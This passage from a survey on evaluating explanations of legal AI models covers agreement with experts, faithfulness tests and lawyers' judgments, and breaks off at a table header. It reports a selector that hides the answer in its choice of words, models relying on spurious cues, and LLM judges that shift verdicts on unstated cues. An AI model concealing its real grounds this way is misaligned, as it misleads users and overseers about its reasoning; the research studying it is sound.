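κ = (precision − share marked) / (1 − share marked)

The expert in the 2021 study marked 36% of the paragraphs, so an R-Precision of 53.6% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.28. This kappa is more than twice what RaVE's models achieved and higher than the kappa between RaVE's lawyers.

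Much of this difference may come from the unit of text used for scoring. Xu and colleagues warn that scoring by paragraph may overestimate agreement between models and experts, just as it can overestimate agreement between two lawyers. The studies also differ in their tasks, their experts and how the models produced rationales, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the unit alone. To find out, researchers would have to score the same highlights using both units.

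Converting scores from one unit of text to another also involves choices. Staliūnaitė and colleagues added up the Integrated Gradients scores of all the words in each paragraph. With this method, a 200-word paragraph whose words each score 0.01 gets a total of 2. A 20-word paragraph whose words each score 0.05 gets a total of 1, so it ranks lower even though each of its words is five times as influential. Averaging the scores would rank the shorter paragraph higher.

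The length of a rationale affects agreement even when the measure corrects for chance. Suppose a model highlights 800 words of an average RaVE case, including every word that either lawyer marked. Its kappa would be about 0.69 with the first lawyer, who marked 485 words on average, but only 0.55 with the second, who marked 373. Xu and colleagues suggest that length may explain why their models agreed slightly better with the first lawyer. But the difference is about 0.02, with standard errors between 0.03 and 0.04, so it may be noise.

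The length of an attribution method's highlights depends on a threshold. Suppose a model gives five sentences scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert marked the first and third.

| Threshold | Sentences highlighted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | First | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | First and second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | First, second and third | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

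The model is the same in every row. A researcher who tried all three thresholds on the test cases and reported the best result would make it look much better than one who chose 0.5 in advance. R-Precision and rank correlations don't require a threshold, so they are better for comparing models. But a program for lawyers has to select sentences to highlight without access to the number an expert would have marked. Researchers should choose its threshold on separate cases, then report precision and recall for the sentences it highlights.

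If a model scores well under those conditions, a lawyer can expect its highlights in similar cases to fall mostly where the annotating experts would have put theirs, which could save a good deal of reading. But a high score doesn't show that the model's label depended on those passages. In Lin and colleagues' program, one part chooses the label and another finds the links, and the second part affects the label only when it finds no links. The program could therefore match the experts' links perfectly and still have labelled the pair for some other reason.

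## How can one test whether a model relied on its rationales?

Researchers can test whether a model relied on its rationales by changing the text and seeing how the output changes. If a matcher calls Ruan's and Zhou's cases a partial match because both courts found a forgery, its confidence should fall when those two findings are deleted and remain mostly intact when everything else is deleted. Yu and colleagues ran such a test on IOT-Match, but the results are weaker than they described.

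Agreement with experts can't replace such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a gold standard of faithful rationales. They also advise against using the correct labels in the test, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well. If a matcher wrongly pairs a drug case with a gun case, a faithful explanation should reflect that mistake, so it will probably look bad to a lawyer.

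Even if explanations help users, that isn't evidence that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who trusted the answers with highlighted content words would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

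### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

The two standard measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven non-legal datasets with human rationales. Both use the probability *p* that the model gives to the label it originally predicted:

- comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)
- sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency because, despite its name, sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it is given only the rationale.

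Suppose a matcher labels Ruan's and Zhou's cases "partial match" and highlights the two findings of forgery.

| Input | Probability of "partial match" |
|---|---|
| Both judgments in full | 0.90 |
| The highlighted sentences alone | 0.70 |
| Both judgments without those sentences | 0.60 |
| Blank text | 0.50 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.20. Whether these scores are good depends on the last row. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) shows why with a model that looks for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The model answered "no attack" even for blank text, so an empty highlight seemed almost perfectly sufficient for one harmless comment. A matcher that answers "mismatch" for two blank pages would have the same problem.

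Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the blank input. They also reverse sufficiency, so that higher is better, and keep both scores between 0 and 1. In this example, their formulas reduce to

normalised sufficiency = (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.50

normalised comprehensiveness = (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75

Giving the model the judgments raises its confidence by 0.40. Giving it only the highlighted sentences produces half of that rise, and deleting them from the judgments removes three quarters of it. Namazov and colleagues use the same normalised measures for ECtHR cases.

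Normalised scores become erratic when the text adds little to the blank input's score. If the blank input had given 0.88 instead of 0.50, the whole text would add only 0.02, and a trivial change of 0.01 would count as half of the text's effect.

The two normalised scores would be equal if the highlights and the rest of the text contributed independently. The highlights alone add 0.20 and the rest alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.40, so a quarter of the rise occurs only when the model has both. Jacovi and Goldberg list independence among the assumptions behind tests like these, and note that it has drawn justified criticism.

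This assumption is especially poor for case matching, because the two forgeries are a reason for a match only together. Deleting one of the findings might lower the probability of a match more than deleting both. Anyone who reports comprehensiveness for a pair of cases needs to say whether they deleted one finding or both.

### When the measures disagree

A rationale can be sufficient without being comprehensive if the text is repetitive. One Wikipedia comment in Carton and colleagues' data contained two insults, but the annotator had highlighted only one. The model kept its prediction when given only the highlighted insult (a sufficiency of 1.0 on their reversed scale). Deleting that insult changed almost nothing (a comprehensiveness of 0.001) because the other was also enough to support the prediction. Court judgments are very repetitive. A forged card may appear in the charge, the facts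 and the finding of guilt, so deleting any one of these leaves the others.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose the matcher's confidence is again 0.90 on the full text:

| What the explanation highlights | Highlight alone | Text without it | Better by |
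|---|---|---|---|
| The findings of forgery, which the facts repeat | 0.85 | 0.80 | sufficiency |
| How each man came to have a forged card | 0.60 | 0.55 | comprehensiveness |

In their view, both measures are valid. A highlight can be a claim that the passages are enough to support the answer or that the answer depends on them, and researchers have to choose the claim that suits the explanation's use. A judge who hopes to read only the highlights needs them to be sufficient, while a lawyer who plans to dispute one passage needs comprehensiveness to know whether the match would survive without it.

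Some tests are also easier for certain methods to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a measure that checks whether the scores of all the parts of a text add up to the total change in the model's output. Several attribution methods guarantee this mathematically, so we learn nothing about a particular explanation when they pass.

A similar caution applies to one of the clearest results in *ERASER*. *ERASER* compared three ways of scoring words in movie reviews by their influence on the same model. One of them, LIME, estimates influence by altering the text and observing the output.

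| | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

These scores are averages over several highlight lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. The last column is the area under a precision–recall curve, with a maximum of 1. LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness but agreed with people hardly more than random scores did. LIME works by altering text, which gives it some advantage in a test that also alters text. Still, a researcher who chose the method that agreed most with people would have picked attention weights, which had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three.

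### Text with pieces missing

Deletion creates text unlike the model's training data. A matcher trained on whole judgments may behave strangely when given only two sentences containing findings of forgery. If its confidence collapses, the reason may be that the findings weren't enough to support the match, or that the input was much shorter than a normal judgment.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how badly masking parts of an input can distort the predictions of a model that detects brain tumours in scans. The model correctly identified a tumour in the full image, but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy". They call this *missingness bias* and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class for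 intact and masked inputs.

Their remedy adjusts the model's output without changing the model. They damage many inputs at random, then fit a linear correction that brings the model's answers on the damaged inputs closer to its answers on the originals. This reduced the bias on medical images, tables and exam questions, and often worked as well as retraining the whole model.

If the missing words mattered, the answer *should* change, and the correction could hide that change. But a linear adjustment of a few output scores can't recover the facts of an individual case, so it mostly corrects a general lean towards one label, which is what a researcher would want to remove. Nobody seems to have tried it on legal matching, where it would be natural to check for a lean towards "mismatch" on short texts.

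A researcher can also replace a passage instead of deleting it. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a procedure, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, for explaining why a model refused someone a loan. It swaps the applicant's details for those of an approved applicant, so no field is left blank. In case matching, a researcher could change "forged an identity card" to "forged a bank card" and leave the rest of the judgment intact. The text would still read like a judgment, but the result would depend on the replacement. A model might react when the identity card becomes a bank card but not when it becomes a passport.

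### Removing and retraining

A more drastic answer to the objection is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the passages that an explanation method ranks highest, in both the training and test data, and train a new model on the remaining training text. Gaps are not unusual for this model because it is trained only on text that has them. If it is much less accurate than the original, the deleted passages were important.

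However, ROAR tests the retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining. The burglary matcher, for example, answers "match" whenever the same court's name heads both judgments, so a faithful explanation would highlight the court's name. If researchers deleted every court's name and retrained, the new model could learn to compare the break-ins and might do just as well. ROAR would then rate the court's name as unimportant, although the original model relied on nothing else. Retraining shows what information the text contains, but not how a particular model used it, which is what sufficiency and comprehensiveness concern.

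Carton and colleagues similarly distinguish a rationale's "incidental" fidelity to a model as it stands from its "potential" fidelity once training has let a model adapt to rationales. Both are useful. Potential fidelity can show that an expert's rationale contains enough information to decide a case, even if an existing model does not use it.

Retraining also introduces a new kind of error. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) finds that ROAR's results can contradict theoretical expectations, partly because the remaining features may reveal the answer. In images, features with negative scores often lie on the object the model has to recognise, so they still reveal it after the positive features are removed. Similarly, if researchers deleted only the passages that support a match between legal cases, differences such as the border crossing in Ruan's case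 would remain, and a new model could learn a lot about the label from them. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since each method and each amount of deleted text needs its own model.

### What IOT-Match's own test found

Yu and colleagues tested faithfulness by changing the inputs to the last part of IOT-Match, which normally receives the selected rationales and the generated explanations. They compared how often the predicted label was correct with these inputs and with others.

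| Input | ELAM | eCAIL |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 68.83% | 71.33% |
| Rationales only | 70.35% | 72.67% |
| Everything except the rationales | 65.01% | 72.40% |
| Explanations only | 71.27% | 68.47% |
| All sentences, plus explanations | 73.65% | 71.33% |
| Rationales, plus explanations | 73.87% | 82.00% |
| Everything except the rationales, plus explanations | 69.98% | 79.20% |

They write that accuracy "drops dramatically" without the rationales. On ELAM, without explanations, it dropped by 3.8 points compared with using all sentences, or about 19 of the 500 test pairs. On eCAIL, it rose by 1.1 points. Even compared with using the rationales alone, the model got only about two fewer of the 750 eCAIL pairs right when they were removed.

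With explanations included, accuracy was 3.9 points lower on ELAM and 2.8 points lower on eCAIL when the rationales were left out. These differences are noticeable but not large. An accuracy of about 70% on 500 pairs has a standard error of roughly two points, though the comparison is somewhat more precise than that because the accuracies were measured on the same pairs.

The ELAM result is more puzzling given how much text was missing. Experts marked about three quarters of each judgment as rationales. If IOT-Match selected a similar share, the model without rationales had only about four sentences from each case, yet it still got 65% of the labels right. If the three labels were equally common, guessing would get 33%, so the leftover sentences would be enough for about nine tenths of the improvement over guessing that the model achieved with the full text.

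The table also lacks a control. Deleting three quarters of the sentences at random might also lower accuracy by four points, and then the drop would show only that the model does worse with less text. *ERASER* reports scores for random highlights for this reason.

On eCAIL, the rationales determine the correct label, because a rule computes the label from their tags. Yet removing the sentences that IOT-Match selected did not hurt the model's performance. IOT-Match may have missed some rationales, which would have stayed in the text. The remaining sentences may also have repeated the same information, since a judgment about a loan may mention the amount and the interest several times. Or the model may never have processed most of the text. BERT can normally process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words), the average eCAIL judgment has 124 sentences, and Yu and colleagues don't explain how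 they fitted such long inputs into it. Whatever the reason, the test failed to detect sentences that are known to decide the label, so its result is weak evidence about whether the model relied on them.

The rows with explanations have a different problem, because IOT-Match generates its explanations from the selected rationales. If Yu and colleagues removed the rationales but kept the same explanations, much of the rationales' content was still there in other words. This could explain why adding explanations to the leftover sentences raised accuracy on eCAIL by 6.8 points. It would also mean that the drops of 3.9 and 2.8 points understate how much the rationales matter.

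Accuracy is the wrong measure here, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg give. It compares the model's answers with the experts' labels, not with the answers the model gave when it had the rationales. If removing the rationales changed the model's answers for 60 pairs, 30 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same even though the rationales had affected all 60 answers.

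### Did each row use a new model?

Yu and colleagues' test resembles ROAR if they trained a new model for each input, or sufficiency and comprehensiveness if they gave different inputs to one trained model. The paper doesn't specify which they did, but two details in it suggest retraining.

First, the row for all sentences matches the results for Sentence-BERT, a separately trained matcher in the paper's main comparison, to two decimal places on all four measures and both datasets. This row therefore almost certainly comes from a different model. Second, the final network of IOT-Match combines the rationales with an explanation, so it can't run without an explanation unless someone changes the network or substitutes another input.

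If every row does use a new model, the test measures how much information about the label different parts of the judgments contain. On ELAM, the rationales contain at least as much usable information as the full text. This is a good result for a selector, but not a surprising one when the selection may be three quarters of the text. The test then isn't evidence about what the original IOT-Match relied on for any pair.

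The eCAIL half of the table also contains errors. The row for all sentences plus explanations repeats the row for all sentences, again on all four measures. If these figures were correct, explanations would make no difference to a model given the full text but would help a model given only part of it by 6.8 points. The repetition is probably a copying mistake, and it leaves no usable comparison between rationales and full text when both come with explanations. In the last row, the paper gives a precision of 79.63%, a recall of 69.45% and an F1 of 79.14%. F1 can't be higher than the average of precision and recall, which is 74.54% here, so the recall is probably a misprint for 79.45%.

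A better test would keep the trained model fixed, delete the rationales from each pair of cases, and measure how far the probability of the model's original label falls. It would then repeat the measurement, deleting the same number of randomly chosen sentences instead. Yu and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could run this test.

### Are select-then-predict models faithful by design?

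Some researchers consider such tests unnecessary for a model like IOT-Match. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) calls select-then-predict models "inherently faithful" because the part that makes the prediction is trained only on the selected rationales. Yu and colleagues likewise write that the rationales and explanations are faithful to the prediction because the model uses them for matching. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this kind of reasoning and hold that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same testing as any other.

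The argument from design holds for the predictor but leaves out the selector, which reads everything. A new version of the burglary matcher could have a selector that picks the break-in sentences if both judgments come from the same court, and routine procedural sentences if they don't. The predictor answers "match" when it receives two break-in sentences. Because its answer depends entirely on the highlighted sentences, the model is faithful in the narrow sense. But the court's name still decides the label, and the highlights don't show this. To detect it, a researcher would have to change the court's name and rerun the selector as well as the predictor.

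A selector can also encode the answer in its choice of words. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) demonstrated this on a fact-checking task, in which a model decides whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim. Holvoet trained a selector and a predictor together and penalised the selector for choosing any word of the claim. The task should be impossible without the claim, and an ordinary model trained on the passages alone reached only 53% accuracy. But the select-then-predict model reached 82% while selecting none of the claim.

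The selector had evidently computed the answer from the full text and encoded it in its choice of words. It could have done this through the position or number of the chosen words, or by selecting commas rather than full stops. When Holvoet gave the same rationales to a model trained separately on full texts, its accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing. The unfamiliar, broken-up input may explain some of that failure, but it doesn't affect the comparison between 82% and 53%. The penalty pushed the models towards this behaviour, but a few learned it without any penalty. They selected only 2 to 4% of the claim and still had a validation accuracy of 85 or 86%.

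The predictor may also receive more than the selected words. In their models for predicting allegations in ECtHR cases, Chalkidis and colleagues represent each paragraph with numbers that also reflect the paragraphs around it. They acknowledge that some information from unselected paragraphs probably reaches the predictor. But removing the selected paragraphs lowered the probability of the predicted labels by 20%, so the models depended on them to some extent.

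IOT-Match is less exposed to both problems. Its final network appears to re-encode the text of the selected sentences without the selector's contextual information. Its selector is trained before the other parts, so training does not reward it for passing a code to the predictor.

The selector's choices can still contain information about the label. The experts who drew the links also chose the match labels, and they presumably linked more sentences in pairs they considered a match. A selector that imitates them will tend to mark more pro rationales in those pairs. The explanation generators receive these pro and con markers, so the number of markers could influence the label through the explanations, regardless of what the sentences say. On eCAIL, counting them would be the correct rule. In either dataset, the selector would have largely determined the label, and a reader can see which sentences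 it linked but not why.

### Explanations that give away their label

IOT-Match's final network could also use stock phrases in the written explanations to predict the label, without relying on anything specific to the two cases. It always receives explanations for all three labels, so it can't identify the right label from the phrases alone. But a generator may write more typical sentences when its label fits the pair, and the network could learn to recognise this.

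Yu and colleagues' countermeasure, the penalty for rationales that fit another pair's explanation better than their own, is a contrastive loss. Let *r* stand for the rationales of a pair, *e* for the explanation that one generator wrote for that pair, and *e′* for an explanation with the same label from another pair. The network represents each of these as a list of numbers, and cos measures how similar two lists are. The penalty is the sum of

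max(0, cos(r, e′) − cos(r, e))

over the three labels and the other pairs in the training batch. If the rationales about forged cards have a similarity of 0.6 to their own explanation and 0.7 to one about gambling, the penalty is 0.1. If the first figure rises to 0.8, the penalty is zero. Since both explanations have the form typical of the same label, the network has to use their content to tell them apart.

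However, a network could get a penalty of zero while ignoring content completely. It would represent all explanations with the same label by the same numbers, so the two similarities would be equal. Contrastive losses often prevent this with a margin, a set amount by which the correct explanation's similarity must exceed the other, but this loss doesn't include one.

Yu and colleagues don't report how IOT-Match performs without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty helps. Researchers could check by swapping explanations between pairs with the same label, for example by giving Ruan's and Zhou's cases three explanations written for two gambling cases. If the predicted labels rarely changed, the network would be making little use of the case details in the explanations.

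## Do rationales that pass the faithfulness tests make sense to lawyers?

A passage can strongly affect a model's prediction and still make little sense to a lawyer. Namazov and colleagues used two methods to find the passages that a classifier of ECtHR cases depended on. They showed a legal expert the results for ten cases, with one set of passages per method for each case. In 16 of the 20 sets, the expert thought the passages neither supported finding a violation nor gave enough information to reach that finding. The task was outcome classification, not case matching, so each set came from a single case.

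Lawyers seldom get to judge rationales that pass the faithfulness tests. Luo (2022), in *Evaluating Explanation Correctness in Legal Decision Making*, criticized research on legal explanations for lacking thorough feedback from experts.

### MaRC and ISR

The classifier uses LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, to predict from the facts of a case whether the Court found a violation of any right. It reached an F1 of 0.77. Guessing would give about 0.5, because the data contained equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

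MaRC, short for "masked rationale creation", gives every word a weight and blanks out the words with low weights. It then adjusts the weights to meet four aims as well as it can:

- the highlighted text alone should preserve the prediction
- the rest of the text should not
- the highlights should be short
- neighbouring words should have similar weights, so that the highlights form phrases

The original MaRC was designed to preserve the correct label. Namazov and colleagues used the classifier's prediction instead, so that the method could also explain the classifier's mistakes.

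For each case, instance-specific rationale extraction (ISR) chooses among seven ways of scoring words, including LIME, attention weights and random scores. With each method, it selects runs of at least five tokens with above-average scores. It then blanks out each selection in turn and keeps the one that changes the prediction most.

| | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from the rationales alone |
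|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Higher is better in every column. MaRC is far ahead in the first two, partly because its first two aims are sufficiency and comprehensiveness under other names. Its scores show that its search found text that affects the classifier's output. ISR does well on comprehensiveness, which is close to what it selects for, but its sufficiency is hardly better than chance.

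Deleting passages at random removed 45% of the confidence that the text had added, so this classifier is easy to disturb. MaRC's score of 0.78 is therefore less impressive than it would be if random selection scored near zero.

MaRC is the most faithful method by the two standard measures, but other measures rank the methods differently. Given only the passages with high attention weights, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.73, almost as high as with the full text. F1 depends only on whether the labels are right, so it can stay the same even when the classifier's confidence falls sharply. The retraining test, ROAR, also produced a different order.

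### What the lawyer read

One lawyer marked rationales in ten cases that the Court had decided against the state, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. A second lawyer then judged 30 documents, three for each case. Each document contained only the passages selected by either the first lawyer, MaRC or ISR, one after another. Neither lawyer knew the cases beforehand.

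The second lawyer judged whether the passages, taken together, supported the conclusion that there was a violation, and whether they were sufficient, meaning that they contained more or less everything needed to reach that conclusion. Nine of the ten ISR documents failed on both counts, as did seven of the ten from MaRC. MaRC's passages were often sufficient in a different sense, in that they moved the classifier a long way towards its original answer, but a lawyer could rarely tell from them what had happened.

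Many of the fragments make little sense, such as "stated that, based" and "000.8. on 28", which is the end of a sum of money followed by a paragraph number and part of a date. In a Russian case about a flat, ISR returned 25 such fragments, and the lawyer commented, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

MaRC's fragments are easier to read, but they often stop just before the important word. In a case about two children whose mother had taken them from Spain to Hungary, one fragment about the father ends with "filed an application for the return of", omitting "the children". MaRC did better in a Slovak case about the sale of a flat, where it picked out hearings that the court had adjourned because the defendant was absent. A lawyer could use these to argue that the proceedings took too long.

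The first lawyer marked whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted parts of them, and kept the facts in chronological order. The order matters especially for the right to a fair trial, where the complaint may rest entirely on the sequence of hearings and appeals.

| | Lawyer | MaRC |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the ten cases | 91 | 168 |
| Tokens in total | 3,959 | 5,183 |
| Tokens per passage | 44 | 31 |

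Namazov and colleagues report that the lawyer's selections were far more sufficient than MaRC's, although they contained about a quarter less text. MaRC's lower sufficiency was therefore not due to selecting too little text.

The comparison favours the lawyer in two ways. First, the researchers had asked the lawyer for facts that support a violation, which is almost exactly what the second lawyer then looked for, whereas MaRC and ISR select whatever text affects the classifier's output. Second, the lawyer's passages appeared in ordinary print, while the programs' passages were in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation and a marker for an unknown character in place of apostrophes. This formatting makes a text harder to follow and reveals its source. It can't explain a fragment like "stated that, based", but it may have turned a borderline verdict or two against MaRC.

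### The price of a verdict

Namazov and colleagues found little guidance on how a lawyer should evaluate a rationale, so four legal experts wrote their own rules. They labelled three pilot decisions independently, met to discuss their disagreements and revised the rules. They repeated this with four more decisions, then two, then three. One of the hardest questions was when a passage "supports" a conclusion.

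During training, each expert spent about an hour on a decision. At that rate, the twelve pilot decisions would have taken the four experts 48 hours combined. The study cost thousands of euros, which is why it has only ten cases and a single lawyer gave the final verdicts.

The team had also planned to judge every passage separately. In a trial on five other cases, the experts found that 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. The team dropped this criterion because a single passage gives so little information about the outcome, although several together can be informative.

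The experts agreed quite well in this trial. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's, compared with a kappa of 0.24 between the two RaVE lawyers. The measures and cases differ, and with so few supportive passages, a few labels can change alpha a lot. Still, it seems plausible that lawyers find it easier to agree that a given fragment is useless than to agree on which parts of a long text matter. If so, asking experts to judge a model's rationales may give more consistent results than asking them to write their own, though they would have to repeat the work for every new model.

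Language models would be much cheaper than lawyers. The researchers asked three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to answer the second lawyer's two questions about the same 30 documents. In some runs, the models first saw the lawyer's verdicts on four other cases about the same right. The highest agreement with the lawyer was a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). Smaller models in an earlier version of the study reached at most 0.29.

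A crude rule of accepting every document in ordinary print and rejecting all the others might have done better. If the lawyer accepted all ten human selections and the four machine selections that did not fail on both counts, that rule would have a kappa of about 0.73.

Two of the models agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the lawyer. Their kappa on sufficiency was 0.87 in one setting. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they are right. All three models recognised the gibberish from the Russian case, so they presumably struggled with more readable passages.

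These models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which might agree with the lawyer much more closely. Anyone who repeats the trial should check whether the verdicts depend on superficial cues. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that various models, judging texts outside law, often changed their verdicts because of cues such as a text's supposed source, usually without mentioning them. Style can also mislead, as in a Polish legal exam described in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), where examiners praised the style of judgments written by language models although the reasoning was often legally unfounded.

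### Right answers on legally irrelevant grounds

If a lawyer rejects a faithful rationale, the model itself may be at fault. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports clear examples in outcome classification. The 2019 dataset it uses counts many inadmissible cases as non-violations. The facts of those cases usually open with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, but in the other cases that information is in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out. A model can therefore recognise many "non-violations" by the word "represented". Inserting this word into the facts of a case with a violation flipped the prediction.

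Paragraph numbers also revealed the answer, because the facts of admissible cases start later in the document and so have higher numbers. A model trained with the numbers had an F1 of about 81%, but the same model's F1 fell to 51% without them. Changing the text was enough to show this, without any attribution method.

To find more cues of this kind, Santosh and colleagues trained simple decision trees to predict outcomes from words and short phrases. They repeatedly removed the words the trees used and trained new trees. An expert on the Court then sorted the collected words into legally relevant and spurious ones. Sorting words takes much less of an expert's time than marking whole cases.

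The researchers then trained the main model to forget the spurious words, along with the length of the text and the state that the applicant was suing. They attached extra networks that try to predict each cue from the main model's internal representation of the case. Training adjusts that representation to minimise

error in predicting the outcome − Σ λ(k) · error in predicting cue k

where λ(k) sets how much cue k counts. The minus sign rewards the main model for making the cues hard to recover. Meanwhile, the extra networks keep trying to recover them.

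The researchers used Integrated Gradients to score how much each paragraph contributed to the models' outputs, then used R-Precision to measure how well the top-scoring paragraphs matched those an expert had marked.

| | Was any article violated? | Which of the alleged articles were violated? |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 28.2% | 36.7% |
| Original model | 29.7% | 41.4% |
| Paragraph numbers deleted | 31.5% | 41.9% |
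| Other cues trained out as well | 34.5% | 44.9% |

On the simpler task, the original model agreed with the expert hardly more than random selection did, despite its F1 of 81%. Training the model not to rely on the cues improved agreement on both tasks without making the predictions noticeably worse. The gains are small, with stronger evidence in the first column (p = 0.013 for the last step) than in the second (p = 0.071). The second column uses paragraphs that the expert in Chalkidis and colleagues' study had marked earlier, so the improvement doesn't just reflect the preferences of whoever chose the spurious words.

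More than half of the top paragraphs were still ones the experts had not marked. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the models had switched to subtler cues, which even a lawyer might struggle to spot. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines the same problem in UK Employment Tribunal cases.

### When the correct rule is known

Nobody can be sure which rule produced the outcome of a real judgment. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) avoided this problem in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* by inventing cases and computing their outcomes from a rule. They could then check whether a neural network had learned each part of the rule.

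One of their rules comes from the Dutch law on when someone must pay for damage. All of its conditions must hold. One condition is imputability, which means the act must be attributable to the person because of fault, a statute or common opinion. The rule depends on ten yes-or-no facts, so there are 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about a third of the possible ones, got 98 to 99% of ordinary test cases right.

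The researchers then tested the networks on cases that met every condition for liability except, in some cases, imputability. When the act was not imputable, the most complex network wrongly predicted that payment was due 87.5% of the time, so imputability had almost no effect on its output. Its overall accuracy was still high because only 16 of the 1,024 possible cases fail on imputability alone. A network that left imputability out completely could be right in 98.4% of all possible cases.

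Better training data can fix this. Another rule grants a fictional welfare benefit if the applicant meets six conditions, one of which concerns the distance to a hospital. In ordinary training data, rejected applicants tend to fail several conditions at once, so a network can ignore some conditions and still reject them. The researchers therefore made a second training set in which every rejected applicant fails exactly one condition.

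| | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy when only distance matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training data | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| One failed condition per rejection | 99.6% | 97.2% |

Ordinary accuracy would not have shown that the second network was better. The same idea would work for case matching. A researcher could take two matching judgments about drugs in a safe, change the drugs in one of them to guns, and check that the label changes to a mismatch.

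These experiments also show that highlighting a relevant feature does not reveal whether a network applies the right rule to it. In a 1993 study that Steging and colleagues repeated, a network had learned that a woman's age mattered for the benefit, but it put the threshold at about 45 instead of 60. An explanation that highlighted her age would be faithful and would make sense to a lawyer, even though the network was applying the wrong rule. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, the same researchers tried LIME and a similar method, SHAP, and concluded that a system's reasoning may be unsound even when it detects the relevant features.

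### Someone else's shovel

The models in these studies are small classifiers, but language models can have similar faults. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them specialised in law. The models had to give a legal judgment on the facts of one case, such as the offence a defendant had committed.

For each case, legal experts chose ten phrases. The researchers hid these phrases in all 1,024 possible combinations and recorded how strongly the model favoured its answer each time. From this they calculated *interactions*, the effects that phrases have in combination. In the simplest version, the interaction between phrases a and b is

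v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

where v is the model's score when only those phrases are visible. If the score is 5 with both, 2 with a, 1 with b and 0 with neither, the interaction is 2. Single phrases have effects too, and the effects of all the combinations together reproduce the model's score for every masked version of the text. The experts also labelled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden, and the researchers counted the share of the total effect that came from legally acceptable combinations.

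In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM, a legal model, correctly answered "assault" when asked about Andy, but only 41.5% of the interaction effects behind this answer were acceptable. Bob's shovel raised the score by 0.93, about twice as much as Charlie's slight injury (0.47). BAI-Law, a Chinese legal model, did little better, at 44.5%. Across the datasets, more than half of the interactions were unreasonable grounds for the answer.

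These percentages depend on strict labels, under which any combination of phrases that must occur together is unacceptable if it includes a single forbidden phrase. But in the facts of the case, Andy and Bob deceived Charlie together, so a lawyer might well read about the shovel to decide whether Andy shares responsibility for the death.

The case also shows how a deletion test can miss phrases that affect the score. The shovel raised the score by 0.93 and the word "injuring" raised it by 0.19, while the word "death" lowered it by 1.04. These effects add up to only 0.08, so a researcher who deleted all three phrases at once might see little change and conclude that the facts about Bob had not affected the score.

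Chen and colleagues have a simpler result that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. In one case, two men with a knife rob someone on a dark road. SaulLM answered "robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer. Over 80% of the effects in the judge and volunteer versions still counted as acceptable, so a high percentage doesn't guarantee that a model treats people equally.

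### What plausibility and faithfulness show together

A rationale can be plausible, faithful, both or neither. For a matcher, the consequences depend on who is reading.

| Rationale | Example | For a developer | For a judge |
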